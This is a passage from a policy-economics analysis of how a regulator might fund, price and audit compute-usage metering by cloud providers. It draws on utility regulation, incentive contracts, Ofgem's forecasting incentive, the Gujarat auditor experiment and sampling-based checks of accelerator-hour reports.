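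Growth could make the guess very expensive. Much of the cost of metering software, staff and reports stays the same when a provider adds chips. If the provider's hours doubled to a billion, a fee of 3.25 cents an hour would bring in $32.5 million, while its costs might rise only slightly from $16.6 million. Such growth is likely, since Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect US computing capacity to grow about fourteenfold between the start of 2026 and 2030. A cap on the provider's total metering revenue, with a modest allowance for each added chip, would be safer than a cap on the price per hour.

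The opening price is another weak point. In February 1983 the MP Mr Eggar told the House of Commons that the formula seemed to assume BT was already reasonably efficient, according to Hansard (1983), the record of parliamentary debates. He asked whether the regulators should have reserve powers to look into costs. His concern also applies to metering. If the metering provider owns $10 million of useless equipment when the regulator sets the opening price, the price starts at 3.90 cents instead of 3.32, and customers keep paying for the waste under the cap. A provider that knows a cap is coming therefore has a reason to inflate its costs beforehand.

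### What the regulator learns

If the fee is based on cost, the provider must show the regulator its invoices, payrolls and equipment lists, some of which also help the regulator check usage reports. If a provider reports 40,000 accelerators but claims the cost of metering 57,000, the discrepancy needs explaining. If it claims to use chip counters but has spent nothing on storing their readings, it probably isn't using them much.

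The books still show only what the provider spent, not how much it needed to spend, and a small compute regulator may not have the accountants to examine them.

A price cap requires less information from year to year than a rate-of-return rule. It was meant partly to reduce the regulator's work, since the minister had asked Littlechild for "regulation with a light rein". But the regulator gives up cost records that could have helped it check the compute reports, and it learns how cheaply the provider can meter only at the next review, if it examines the accounts then. A provider that expects the review may delay savings or move costs into the year the regulator will examine. Without any cost accounting, the regulator would mostly be guessing where to set the cap, so a price cap saves less paperwork than it first appears to.

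The regulator must also be willing to let the provider keep what it saves. Littlechild found this hard when, as electricity regulator, he reset the caps of 14 distribution companies in Britain between 1993 and 1995. Newspapers thought the companies' profits excessive, and several called for his resignation. He eventually reopened his review and tightened the caps he had proposed. He later wrote that he was attempting incentive regulation while the media demanded rate-of-return regulation. A metering fee would attract less attention than household electricity bills, but a large profit from a compulsory fee would still be hard to defend.

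For a regulator that cannot predict savings well or cannot tolerate very high profits, Brown and Sappington suggest sharing the earnings. The provider in the example might have to give back half of any return above 11 per cent of its $40 million, or $4.4 million. If it cuts its costs by $3 million while still charging the opening price, it earns $6.6 million. It gives back $1.1 million, half of the $2.2 million excess, and keeps $1.9 million of its saving. The provider has less reason to cut costs than under a pure cap, and the regulator has to audit its earnings every year.

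The regulator can also base each provider's fee on what the other providers spend, which economists call yardstick regulation. If three comparable providers meter at 2.4, 2.7 and 3.0 cents an hour, the regulator would pay a fourth 2.7 cents. If the fourth provider's own costs are 3.32 cents, it loses $3.1 million a year until it cuts them, and overstating them would not raise its fee. Brown and Sappington cite studies in which Scandinavian electricity companies became more productive particularly fast under such rules.

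But compute providers may differ too much for a simple average. A provider with one type of chip in two buildings can meter more cheaply than one with six types in twenty. Littlechild once recommended the same X for all ten regional water authorities and now thinks he underestimated the difficulties. The government had found that the authorities' costs and investment needs were very different. A regulator could adjust for size and hardware, but with only a handful of large providers, it would have little data to estimate the adjustments. It could instead let each provider choose between sets of payment terms, designed so that the choice reveals the provider's costs.

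### When savings reduce accuracy

Under a price cap, a provider keeps whatever it saves on metering, whether by finding cheaper storage or by leaving broken counters unrepaired. A duty to report without a fee has the same effect, because it is in practice a price cap of zero. Current laws impose such a duty, so they already create the incentive to skimp that economists associate with price caps.

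In other industries, caps have sometimes reduced quality. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) found that US electricity customers had longer interruptions under incentive regulation between 1993 and 1999, except where the rules included financial penalties for poor service. Brown and Sappington, who review the study, do not give the size of the effect. In Britain, Domah and Pollitt (2001) found that the quality of electricity service improved between 1985 and 1998, but the industry was also being privatised, so the cap may not have caused the improvement.

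In Britain, *The Impact of Privatisation and Liberalisation upon British Telecom* (Foreman-Peck) reports that complaints about the telephone industry peaked in 1987, three years after BT's privatisation, and that the share of customers who rated BT's service as efficient fell from eight in ten in 1983. Here too, a new owner, new competitors and a price cap arrived at about the same time. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009) reported that Ontario's electricity had become less reliable after ten years of incentive regulation, but a decline over a decade can have many causes. The US study is the most useful of these for designing a fee because it compares plans with and without penalties.

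Regulators have chosen penalties of very different sizes. In Hawaii, the electricity company pays nothing if its reliability is within one standard deviation of its historical level. If reliability falls more than two standard deviations below that level, the company loses up to 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) of its return. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has used penalties and rewards of up to 250 basis points.

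On $40 million of metering equipment, a deduction of 20 basis points comes to $80,000 a year, and one of 250 basis points comes to $1 million. If a provider can save $1 million a year by neglecting its counters, the smaller deduction won't deter it and the larger one only cancels the saving. Since the regulator will not notice every lapse, it should base deductions on the whole metering fee, or make them larger still, instead of using a small percentage of the return on equipment. These deductions for poor metering are separate from the much larger penalties for false usage reports.

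Poor metering is also harder to notice than poor electricity service. A household knows when its lights go out, but a developer has no reason to complain if its provider misses a tenth of its accelerator-hours, and may be pleased. The regulator has to look for lapses itself. A quality standard could cover four things, with limits such as these to start from:

| What the regulator measures | Possible standard | How it checks |
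|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Meters cover at least 99.5% of billed accelerator-hours | Compare meter records with invoices |
| Accuracy | Counters come within 5% of the true number of operations | Run a test program with a known number of operations |
| Speed | Threshold notices arrive within three days | Compare the date of the notice with the usage log |
| Records | No more than 1% of readings missing in a month | Inspect randomly chosen logs |

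These limits are illustrative, and a regulator would need a year or so of measurements to know which ones are realistic. Hawaii can allow for normal variation because it has records of past outages, but a new metering scheme has no such records. That is a good reason to start with a cost-based fee while the regulator learns what metering costs and how accurate it is. The regulator could then switch to a price cap with quality standards. It should examine the first years' costs carefully before it sets the opening price, for the reason the MP gave in 1983.

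The first cap should also be short. Brown and Sappington say that electricity plans commonly last four or five years, and that shorter ones suit a regulator that knows little about possible savings. Two or three years seems more sensible for metering, given how quickly providers replace their chips. The terms should state when either side can reopen them. Alberta allows this for unforeseen events outside the company's control that change its return on equity by at least 40 basis points. If a compute regulator demands a new kind of counter mid-period, the provider should be able to recover the cost. Otherwise, it will install the cheapest one that technically complies.

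### Regulating the price of compute itself

Some critics of the cloud industry want governments to treat it like an electricity or telephone network, mainly because of the largest providers' market power. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet earned 66 per cent of global cloud revenue in late 2024. He cites the UK communications regulator's findings that their profits were well above what it would expect in a competitive market. Customers find it hard to compare prices because large buyers get private discounts and start-ups get credits, and switching providers is expensive. One large provider gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to supply a big AI partner.

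In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) compare this to nineteenth-century railways, which secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 per cent while farmers paid the full rate. They want state utility commissions to enforce transparent prices, equal treatment and technical standards that let customers combine or change providers. They argue that compute suits this kind of regulation because it is "highly quantifiable and meterable".

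That is true of accelerator-hours but much less true of what a customer gets from them. An hour on an H100 with fast links to thousands of others is worth more to a developer than an hour on an isolated one. Ramzanali counts 356 products in Amazon's cloud catalogue alone. A commission that set prices would have to decide which of these are comparable, and revisit those decisions with every new chip.

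The usual economic reason for utility regulation also applies only partly to cloud computing. Brown and Sappington defend regulating electricity networks because building a second set of wires to every house would be prohibitively expensive, but cloud companies have already built competing data centres. Nie and colleagues reply that a single large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most newcomers out. High entry costs are a stronger argument for making it easier to switch between existing providers than for having a commission set the price.

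Beesley and Littlechild (1989), in *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom*, conclude that price regulation is likely to work better where technology changes slowly. AI computing technology changes quickly. Heim and Egan assumed a price of $5 per accelerator-hour in 2023, and *EngGPT2* assumed €2 in 2026. These assumptions concern different projects and are not a price index, but a cap that started at $5 and fell by 2 per cent a year would still have been about $4.70 after three years, too high to protect anyone.

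A cost-based price would extend the Averch-Johnson effect to whole data centres. If the permitted return exceeded the cost of capital by two percentage points, each $1 billion spent on unnecessary chips and buildings would add $20 million a year to the provider's profit, and customers would pay for the idle machines.

The case for rules on equal treatment is stronger than the case for rules on price levels. Ramzanali proposes six measures, including separating cloud businesses from AI businesses, banning discrimination between similar customers, making data easier to transfer and requiring know-your-customer checks. He would require providers to disclose their pricing policies, but he does not propose setting their prices. These measures address secret discounts and favoured partners more directly than a price cap would, and they don't require a regulator to know what an accelerator-hour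 should cost.

Whether providers charge too much is a separate question from whether they report honestly, since a provider with fair prices can still hide a customer's training run. A government could introduce metering, quality standards and penalties without regulating prices, even in a perfectly competitive cloud market. Ramzanali likewise says that each of his six measures, including the customer checks, would work without the others.

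The two kinds of regulation do affect each other. If published prices replaced private discounts, an auditor could roughly check the hours a provider reports by dividing its revenue by its prices. Lower prices would also reduce the profit a provider protects by hiding a contract. If the margin on the $400 million contract in the earlier example fell from $100 million to $40 million, an unconnected provider would have 60 per cent less to gain. But the gain for a provider that owned 27 per cent of the developer would fall only from $640 million to $580 million, so price regulation would do little to deter the providers with the strongest reasons to misreport.

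The two should also differ in scope. Ramzanali leaves out private clouds, where a company uses only its own computers, because they do not distort the market. A reporting scheme with the same exclusion would miss a developer that trains its largest models in its own data centres. Compute reporting could also stall in Congress if lawmakers made it part of a plan to regulate cloud prices. After the House of Representatives investigated digital markets in 2020, its antitrust subcommittee considered several bills with support from both parties, but Congress passed none of them.

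## Menus of contracts that reveal a provider's costs

A provider that could run its metering programme for $14 million a year gains $2 million if the regulator believes it needs $16 million. If the regulator cuts every claim by an eighth, a provider that really needs $16 million loses money, and the others start asking for more.

A menu of contracts avoids this problem if a provider with low costs earns the most from one option and a provider with high costs earns the most from another.

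### Two versions of the idea

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, assumed that the regulator never sees the firm's costs. The regulator sets a price and subsidy for each possible cost in advance, and the firm then reports its cost. Suppose one provider can meter an accelerator-hour for 2.5 cents and another for 3.5 cents. If the regulator pays 3.5 cents an hour for 500 million hours to any provider that reports that cost, the lower-cost provider gains $5 million by reporting it falsely. If the regulator buys detailed metering of only 200 million hours at the higher rate, the false report gains $2 million, so the regulator can get an honest report by leaving the lower-cost provider a $2 million profit. This is a poor bargain for a compute regulator, because it saves on the fee by leaving 300 million of the higher-cost provider's hours without detailed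 metering.

In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), Laffont and Tirole assumed that the regulator can audit what the firm spent but cannot tell whether a high bill reflects difficult circumstances or a lack of effort. Their contracts differ in how much of its own cost the firm bears. This approach, which they extended in a 1993 book, suits metering better because the provider can meter every customer whichever contract it chooses.

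### The conditions for two types of provider

Suppose a contract pays a fixed sum T and refunds part of the audited costs, leaving the provider to bear a share b. Let c be the provider's yearly cost before it looks for savings. Finding savings takes work that does not appear in the metering accounts, such as the time of engineers who would otherwise be on other projects. Let v(b) be what the provider gains from savings after allowing for that work. It grows with b, because a provider that bears more of its costs keeps more of each saving. Then

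profit = T − b × c + v(b)

Costs here include a normal return on capital, so a profit of zero is enough to keep the provider in business.

The regulator wants the low-cost provider, with cost c_L, to take a fixed payment T_L and bear all its costs (b = 1). It wants the high-cost provider, with cost c_H, to take a smaller fixed sum T_H and bear only a share b. Two conditions matter most:

Participation: T_H − b × c_H + v(b) ≥ 0

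Truth-telling: T_L − c_L + v(1) ≥ T_H − b × c_L + v(b)

Participation means that the high-cost provider does not lose money. The right-hand side of the truth-telling condition is what the low-cost provider would earn by posing as a high-cost one. It would have the same contract as the high-cost provider but lower costs, so it would earn b × (c_H − c_L) more. Since the high-cost provider earns at least zero,

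low-cost provider's profit ≥ b × (c_H − c_L)

Economists call this profit an information rent. If the regulator tries to take it away, either the low-cost provider lies or the high-cost provider drops out. The regulator can shrink the rent by lowering b, but then the high-cost provider has less reason to save. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, summarise the menu that best balances these two effects. The most efficient firm has the full incentive to save, less efficient firms have a weaker one, and the least efficient firm that takes part earns no rent.

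### A metering programme in numbers

Suppose a low-cost provider starts from $14 million a year and a high-cost provider from $16 million, and the regulator thinks each type equally likely. Either can save $2 million through unrecorded work worth $0.5 million, and another $2 million through further work worth $1.5 million. The regulator offers two contracts:

- Fixed: $13 million a year, whatever the provider spends.
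- Shared: $7.5 million a year plus half of audited costs.

Under the fixed contract, both kinds of saving are worth making for the provider. Under the shared contract, the provider keeps half of each saving, so it makes only the first $2 million in savings.

| | Fixed contract | Shared contract |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost provider | Receives 13, spends 10, unrecorded work 2: profit $1 million | Receives 13.5, spends 12, unrecorded work 0.5: profit $1 million |
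| High-cost provider | Receives 13, spends 12, unrecorded work 2: loss of $1 million | Receives 14.5, spends 14, unrecorded work 0.5: profit zero |

Neither provider gains by posing as the other. The low-cost provider earns $1 million under either contract, so the regulator would add a few thousand dollars to the fixed payment in the contract meant for it, to give it a reason to choose that one. The $1 million is the rent in the formula, half of the $2 million cost gap.

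| Scheme | Paid to low-cost provider | Paid to high-cost provider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund all audited costs | $14 million | $16 million | $15 million |
| One fixed payment that both can accept | $14 million | $14 million | $14 million |
| The menu | $13 million | $14.5 million | $13.75 million |
| If the regulator knew each provider's costs | $12 million | $14 million | $13 million |

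The menu beats a single fixed payment by only $250,000 a year. It does better when low-cost providers are common. If two-thirds of providers were low-cost, the regulator should refund everything under the shared contract and set the fixed payment at $12 million. Its average payment would then be $13.3 million.

If metering costs were perfectly predictable, which they never are, the regulator could also halve the low-cost provider's profit by paying under the shared contract only if audited costs came to exactly $14 million. A low-cost provider would then have to give up its savings to pass as a high-cost one.

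To write the menu, the regulator needs to know the likely range of costs, the odds that a provider's costs are high or low, and how hard savings are to find. If it underestimates costs and a high-cost provider actually starts from $17 million, that provider loses $0.5 million even on the shared contract. The provider cannot refuse a legal duty to report, but it can turn away large customers or neglect its meters.

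Padding is a worse problem, because under the shared contract a provider that charges $1 million of unrelated spending to its metering account gets half of it back. A low-cost provider that can pad its costs this way earns $1.5 million on the shared contract and $1 million on the fixed one, so it takes the shared one, and the regulator wrongly concludes that its costs are high. The regulator therefore still needs auditors, at least for providers that choose to share costs.

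This approach also needs a regulator that can make payments. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies Baron and Myerson's problem when the regulator can set prices but cannot pay or charge the firm. It shows that, under certain conditions, the regulator's best option is a simple price cap. A compute regulator that can limit what providers charge customers for metering but has no budget of its own would be in much the same position.

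### Ofgem's table

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, ran the most thorough practical test of a menu. In 2004 it introduced what became the information quality incentive (IQI) for the companies that run local electricity networks. Each company forecast its total spending for the coming price control period, and Ofgem made its own estimate. The company's forecast, as a percentage of Ofgem's estimate, determined its spending allowance, its share of any saving or overspend, and an upfront reward or penalty.

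The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), a ruling on an appeal, reproduces the table for an eight-year price control. This is an excerpt, in pounds per £100 of Ofgem's estimate:

| | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 | 107.5 |
| Company's share of savings and overspends | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
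| Upfront reward or penalty | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −3.9 |
| Result if it spends 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Result if it spends 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Result if it spends 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Result if it spends 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 | −9.6 |

A company that expects to spend 110 does best by forecasting 110. Its allowance is then 102.5, because Ofgem gives its own estimate a weight of 75 per cent and the company's forecast 25 per cent. The company overspends by 7.5 and bears 55 per cent of that, so after a small upfront reward it loses 4.1, allowing for rounding. If it forecasts 120, it overspends by only 5 and bears half of that, or 2.5, but it also pays a penalty of 1.8 and loses 4.3 in total. If it forecasts 100, it receives 1.7 upfront but bears 60 per cent of an overspend of 10, and again loses 4.3. In every row, the best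 result is in the column that matches what the company spends.

The upfront sum makes an accurate forecast the company's best choice. Without it, a company that expected to spend 100 would have done best in the published table by forecasting 130, which would have gained it 3.4.

Being honest pays best, but only just. The table's figures imply that a wrong forecast costs a company

0.0025 × (forecast − actual spending)²

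A forecast ten points too high therefore costs the company about 0.25 per £100. On a $16 million metering programme, that would be $40,000, which is hardly enough to influence anyone. But if exaggerated forecasts persuaded Ofgem to raise its estimate by one point, the company spending 110 would gain about 0.6, more than twice what the exaggeration cost it. Ofgem did base its estimates partly on a comparison of the companies' forecasts.

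### What the companies did

Ofgem fast-tracked one group of companies, approving its plans early. The other five groups' forecasts ended up between 3.8 and 13.4 per cent above Ofgem's estimates. Each group would lose between £9.5 million and £345 million if it spent what it had forecast. UK Power Networks, the group with the largest gap, blamed a sizeable part of it on information that became available late and on disagreements about efficient costs. The companies also pointed out that they cut £743 million from their plans between the first and second submissions. The cuts show that pressure from the regulator worked, but they don't show how much of that pressure came from the table.

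Ofgem then relaxed the table after the companies had filed their plans. It had lowered its own estimates late in the process, which left every remaining company facing an upfront penalty, and it wanted some to still be rewarded. The change cut the combined penalty from about £290 million to £3 million. British Gas appealed, arguing that the change could not improve forecasts already made and would lead companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would stop trusting the scheme if it never rewarded the better forecasts. The ruling in *British Gas Trading Limited* accepted that some adjustment was justified but found this one too generous, and added £78 million to the penalties.

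By 2018 Ofgem could compare companies' forecasts with several years of spending. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reports that the forecasts had been systematically higher than what companies by then expected to spend, with gaps in its chart ranging from 1 to 23 per cent. Ofgem could not tell how much of this was real efficiency and how much was padding in the original forecasts, although the table was supposed to make padding unprofitable.

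### Why Ofgem replaced it

Ofgem's *Decision* (2018) concluded that neither the IQI nor fast-tracking seemed to "work in the way intended". Part of the problem was complexity. Ofgem noted that giving the company's forecast a weight of 25 per cent raised the allowance for higher forecasts, which the upfront penalty then had to cancel out. Removing the weighting could have produced the same rewards with less confusion. The rewards also varied too little with the accuracy of the forecast. In the table for gas distribution, a company that spent 85 after forecasting 105 earned only 0.3 less than one that had correctly forecast 85. Ofgem considered a table that would have raised the difference to 2.

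Ofgem chose a different approach for the next electricity distribution price control. Oxera (2020), an economics consultancy, describes a proposal to base each company's share of savings on how confident Ofgem is in its own estimate of the costs. In an example from Ofgem's 2018 options, Ofgem can independently estimate £600 of every £1,000 of costs. The company gets half of any saving on that part and nothing on the rest, so its overall share is 30 per cent. A company can no longer pick a larger share by filing a particular forecast.

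A separate Business Plan Incentive now rewards plans that, according to the law firm Ashurst, offer better value than business as usual and provide information that helps Ofgem set the price control. Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations* reports rewards and penalties of up to 11.8 basis points of return on equity in the latest round, with six of the eight companies rewarded. Ofgem allowed 85 per cent of the baseline spending that companies requested, compared with 84 per cent in the previous round. Companies therefore still request much more than Ofgem thinks they need, and it is unclear whose estimates are closer to the true costs.

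Ofgem had 14 local network companies to compare and long records of their spending. A new compute metering scheme would have neither, so its regulator would lack an independent cost estimate to set as 100 and could not build a table like Ofgem's. It would be more realistic to audit providers' costs for a year or two, then offer them a simple choice between a fixed-price contract and a cost-sharing one.

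### Comparing providers with each other

Yardstick regulation instead bases a provider's fee on what other providers spend. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) shows that identical firms regulated this way each cut their costs as far as is worthwhile for society. He compares this to how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a set amount for each group of diagnoses.

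Medicare can compare many hospitals, but with only five compute providers, a formula that adjusts for the number of chips, sites and chip types has four unknowns to estimate from five observations.

A small group of providers can also collude. Suppose metering costs each of four providers 2.7 cents an hour, but all four book enough unrelated spending as metering costs to show 3.5 cents. Each then receives 3.5 cents an hour and gains $4 million on 500 million hours. None of them would gain from doing this alone, but a loose agreement would be enough for them to do it together.

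Bids are another way to learn about costs. Ofgem decided to open more large, separable projects to competition partly because bids reveal information and provide benchmarks. Independent firms could bid to install power meters at data centres or to audit records. Chip counters would be harder to put out to tender because they are part of the provider's own systems.

### The ratchet effect

A provider that reveals low costs this year can expect a lower fee next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it can cause a menu that works well once to fail when it is offered repeatedly.

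In the two-contract example, a low-cost provider that takes the fixed contract earns $1 million. The regulator then knows its costs and next time offers $12 million, which leaves the provider no profit. If the provider takes the shared contract, it also earns $1 million, but the regulator assumes its costs are high and next time offers a fixed $14 million, on which it earns $2 million. For a provider that values each future dollar at 90 cents today, posing as high-cost is worth an extra $1.8 million.

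The regulator could raise the first fixed payment to $14.8 million to make up for this. But then a high-cost provider would also take the fixed contract, earn $0.8 million and later turn down the $12 million offer. With these numbers, the menu separates the two types only if the shared contract refunds at least 90 per cent of costs, which leaves a high-cost provider little reason to cut them.

Laffont and Tirole proved more generally that if firms' possible costs cover a continuous range and the regulator cannot commit to its future terms, no first-period scheme gets every firm to reveal its costs. They mention garment workers at Levi's who reportedly hid stock to avoid looking too productive. If the regulator can commit, the best policy in their model is to offer the same menu again and ignore what it has learned. Such a commitment is politically difficult because one government cannot easily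 bind the next. Short price periods make the ratchet effect worse because the regulator can use what it has learned sooner.

*Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* finds that the ratchet effect disappears if the regulator uses the relationship between firms' costs to set their terms, even when that relationship is weak. Each provider's terms then depend less on what it has revealed about itself. But this again requires that providers' costs move together and that providers do not coordinate the figures they report.

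### Why a menu says nothing about usage

A menu reveals a provider's metering costs but doesn't show what customers did with the chips. A low-cost provider can choose the fixed contract, run excellent meters for $10 million, and then delete a customer from its return. The menu in the example works by offering a profit of only $1 million, while hiding a large customer may protect a contract worth $100 million.

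A regulator might try to pay providers directly for usage information, with a fee for each accelerator-hour they report, but a fee large enough to stop them from hiding usage would also reward them for inventing it. Suppose the $100 million contract involves a training run of 30 million hours. At 3.32 cents an hour, hiding the run costs the provider only about $1 million in lost fees. To match the $100 million, the fee would have to be $3.33 an hour. But an hour rents for about $2, so a provider could set up a shell customer, pay full price for 30 million hours, and still make $40 million, without running the chips if nobody checked.

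Invented hours waste money and set off false warnings about customers near a threshold. A provider can also use them to prevent real warnings. If it reports a developer's hours under fifty fictitious small customers, it collects the same fee and its total still matches the electricity bill.

The safest payment is a flat sum for each complete return, whatever figures it contains. A regulator could also pay for accuracy by deducting a fixed amount for every hour that the reported figure is above or below an independently verified one, so that exaggeration and concealment both cost the provider money. But this works only where a verified figure exists and the provider has no control over it. Even then, deterring a lie worth $100 million would require penalties as well as deductions.

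Proposals to regulate AI by auction also depend on the regulator being able to check what it rewards. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che et al., 2024) proposes that developers submit models to a regulator, which rejects any below a minimum standard of compliance. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the more compliant model in each pair an extra reward, such as a tax credit. Developers have a reason to exceed the minimum because the regulator tests every model itself. It has no such test for usage reports, so a prize for the highest or lowest reported use would encourage false reports. A contest could work for the quality of the meters. For example, the regulator could have two providers run a test program whose usage it already knows, and reward the one whose meter comes closer to the correct figure.

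## Auditing reports and gathering independent evidence

A false usage report can look exactly like a true one, so an auditor has to check it against other information. Comparing the provider's own totals with each other is the cheapest check, and inspecting a random selection of accounts costs more. Sensors, signed records from chips and other evidence that the provider cannot easily alter cost the most, and some of them don't work reliably yet.

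### Reconciling the hours

During every hour of a month, an installed chip is in use, idle or out of service. Complete accounts should therefore satisfy

installed chips × hours = declared use + idle time + maintenance

The return has to cover everyone, so the provider adds one line for all the customers too small to report individually. For a site with 100,000 H100s and a 720-hour month, the result might look like this:

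| Item | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 100,000 chips × 720 hours | 72 million |
| Declared use | 66 million |
| Idle or in repair | 4 million |
| Unexplained | 2 million |

The unexplained hours are less than 3 per cent of the total, but they equal about 2,800 chips running all month. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 2.8 × 10^24 operations a month and 3.4 × 10^25 a year. The yearly total is more than three times the EU's threshold, so a small percentage gap at a large site can conceal a run that the developer has to report. Three sites with the same gap could together complete a run of 10^26 operations within a year.

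The 4 million idle hours deserve as much attention as the unexplained hours, because a provider hiding a run would probably report it as idle time rather than leave a gap. If all the idle and unexplained hours were really in use, they would be enough for 1.0 × 10^26 operations in a year. The auditor should ask for power readings from the idle racks. For the repairs, it should ask for work orders and the serial numbers of replaced parts.

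The auditor has to establish the number of installed chips independently of the provider. If the provider bought 104,000 chips but lists only 100,000, its accounts can still balance while omitting the 2.9 million chip-hours a month that the other 4,000 supply. The auditor can start from the manufacturer's sales records and then count the chips in a random selection of racks.

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with small percentages. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, takes a plant's opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with the closing stock. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero, because material sticks in pipes and scales are imperfect. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per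 cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms. The Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so it also relies on seals, cameras and inspections.

Computing is easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because an auditor can count chips and hours exactly. Innocent discrepancies therefore come from lost logs, crashes and jobs that run across two billing periods, and a regulator can require them to be small. But a nuclear inspector who doubts last month's figure can weigh the stock again, whereas nobody can find out what a chip did last month unless someone recorded it at the time.

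The auditor should keep a running total of the gaps from month to month. Suppose that honest errors at a site average zero, with a standard deviation of 500,000 hours a month. A provider that diverts 400,000 hours a month would not stand out in any single month. After a year it would have diverted 4.8 million hours, while the total of the honest errors, if they are independent from month to month, would have a standard deviation of only about 1.7 million.

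Baker and colleagues also propose reconciling reported chip-hours with finished work. The auditor divides the number of operations in a declared job by a chip's peak throughput multiplied by the best utilisation achievable on such a job, and accepts only that many chip-hours. This can expose a job that took too long because the chips were running something else too, but it can raise false alarms. For example, at 43 per cent utilisation, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed only 25 million of the 31 million chip-hours that Meta reported, so an auditor would have to ask about the other 6 million.

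An unexplained gap justifies asking questions but doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster, and partial penalties.

### Choosing what to inspect

Reconciliation cannot show whether the 66 million declared hours belong to the customers named in the return. To check this, the auditor has to examine individual accounts and compare each contract with invoices, payments, the provider's access logs and the customer's own scheduling records.

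If K of N accounts are false and the auditor inspects n at random, the chance of finding at least one false account is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 300 accounts, 3 of them false and 60 inspected, the chance that all three are among the 240 uninspected accounts is 240/300 × 239/299 × 238/298, or 51 per cent. The auditor therefore has about a 49 per cent chance of finding at least one.

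| False accounts among 300 | 30 inspected | 60 inspected | 160 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 53% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 90% |
| 10 | 66% | 90% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that an inspection always exposes a false account. If it does so only 70 per cent of the time, the 49 per cent figure falls to 36 per cent.

Unfortunately, the first row is the most realistic for a large training run, because a single account can hold the whole run. The auditor should therefore inspect all the largest accounts and randomly sample the rest.

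The auditor can also sample hours instead of accounts, by picking a chip and a moment at random and asking for evidence of what the chip was doing. If a share p of the hours is falsely reported, k checks find at least one false report with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The 2 million unexplained hours in the example are 2.8 per cent of the total. If the provider had attributed them to invented customers, 100 checks would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting in 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent confidence, however many records there are.

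The provider should file its return and hand over a digital fingerprint of the underlying logs before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it can alter the sampled records before the auditor sees them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A provider that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions.

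Under the existing rules, audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. Half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, entered a new system with four parts:

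1. Each plant had to accept an auditor picked by lot.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Each had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat.
4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

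Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do this. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. Duflo and her co-authors introduced the four parts of the new system together, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed, although other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries.

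Most of the package would be easy to adapt to compute. The regulator could approve a panel of audit firms, exclude any that sell other services to the provider, and assign one at random each year. If an audit costs $2 million and the provider has 500 million accelerator-hours, a levy of 0.4 cents an hour would pay for it. That is 0.2 per cent of a $2 hourly rental price.

The repeat visits are harder to copy. A plant that pollutes this week will probably still pollute in two weeks, but a training job may be over by then. The second team would have to arrive while the job is still running or re-examine preserved logs that the provider can no longer change.

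### Filling gaps in the record

A provider with something to hide may find it safer to lose a reading than to falsify one. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Part 75 regulation addresses this problem for emissions meters on power-plant chimneys. It requires a value for every operating hour, even when the meter is broken, and the substitute value becomes less favourable to the plant as its monitoring record gets worse.

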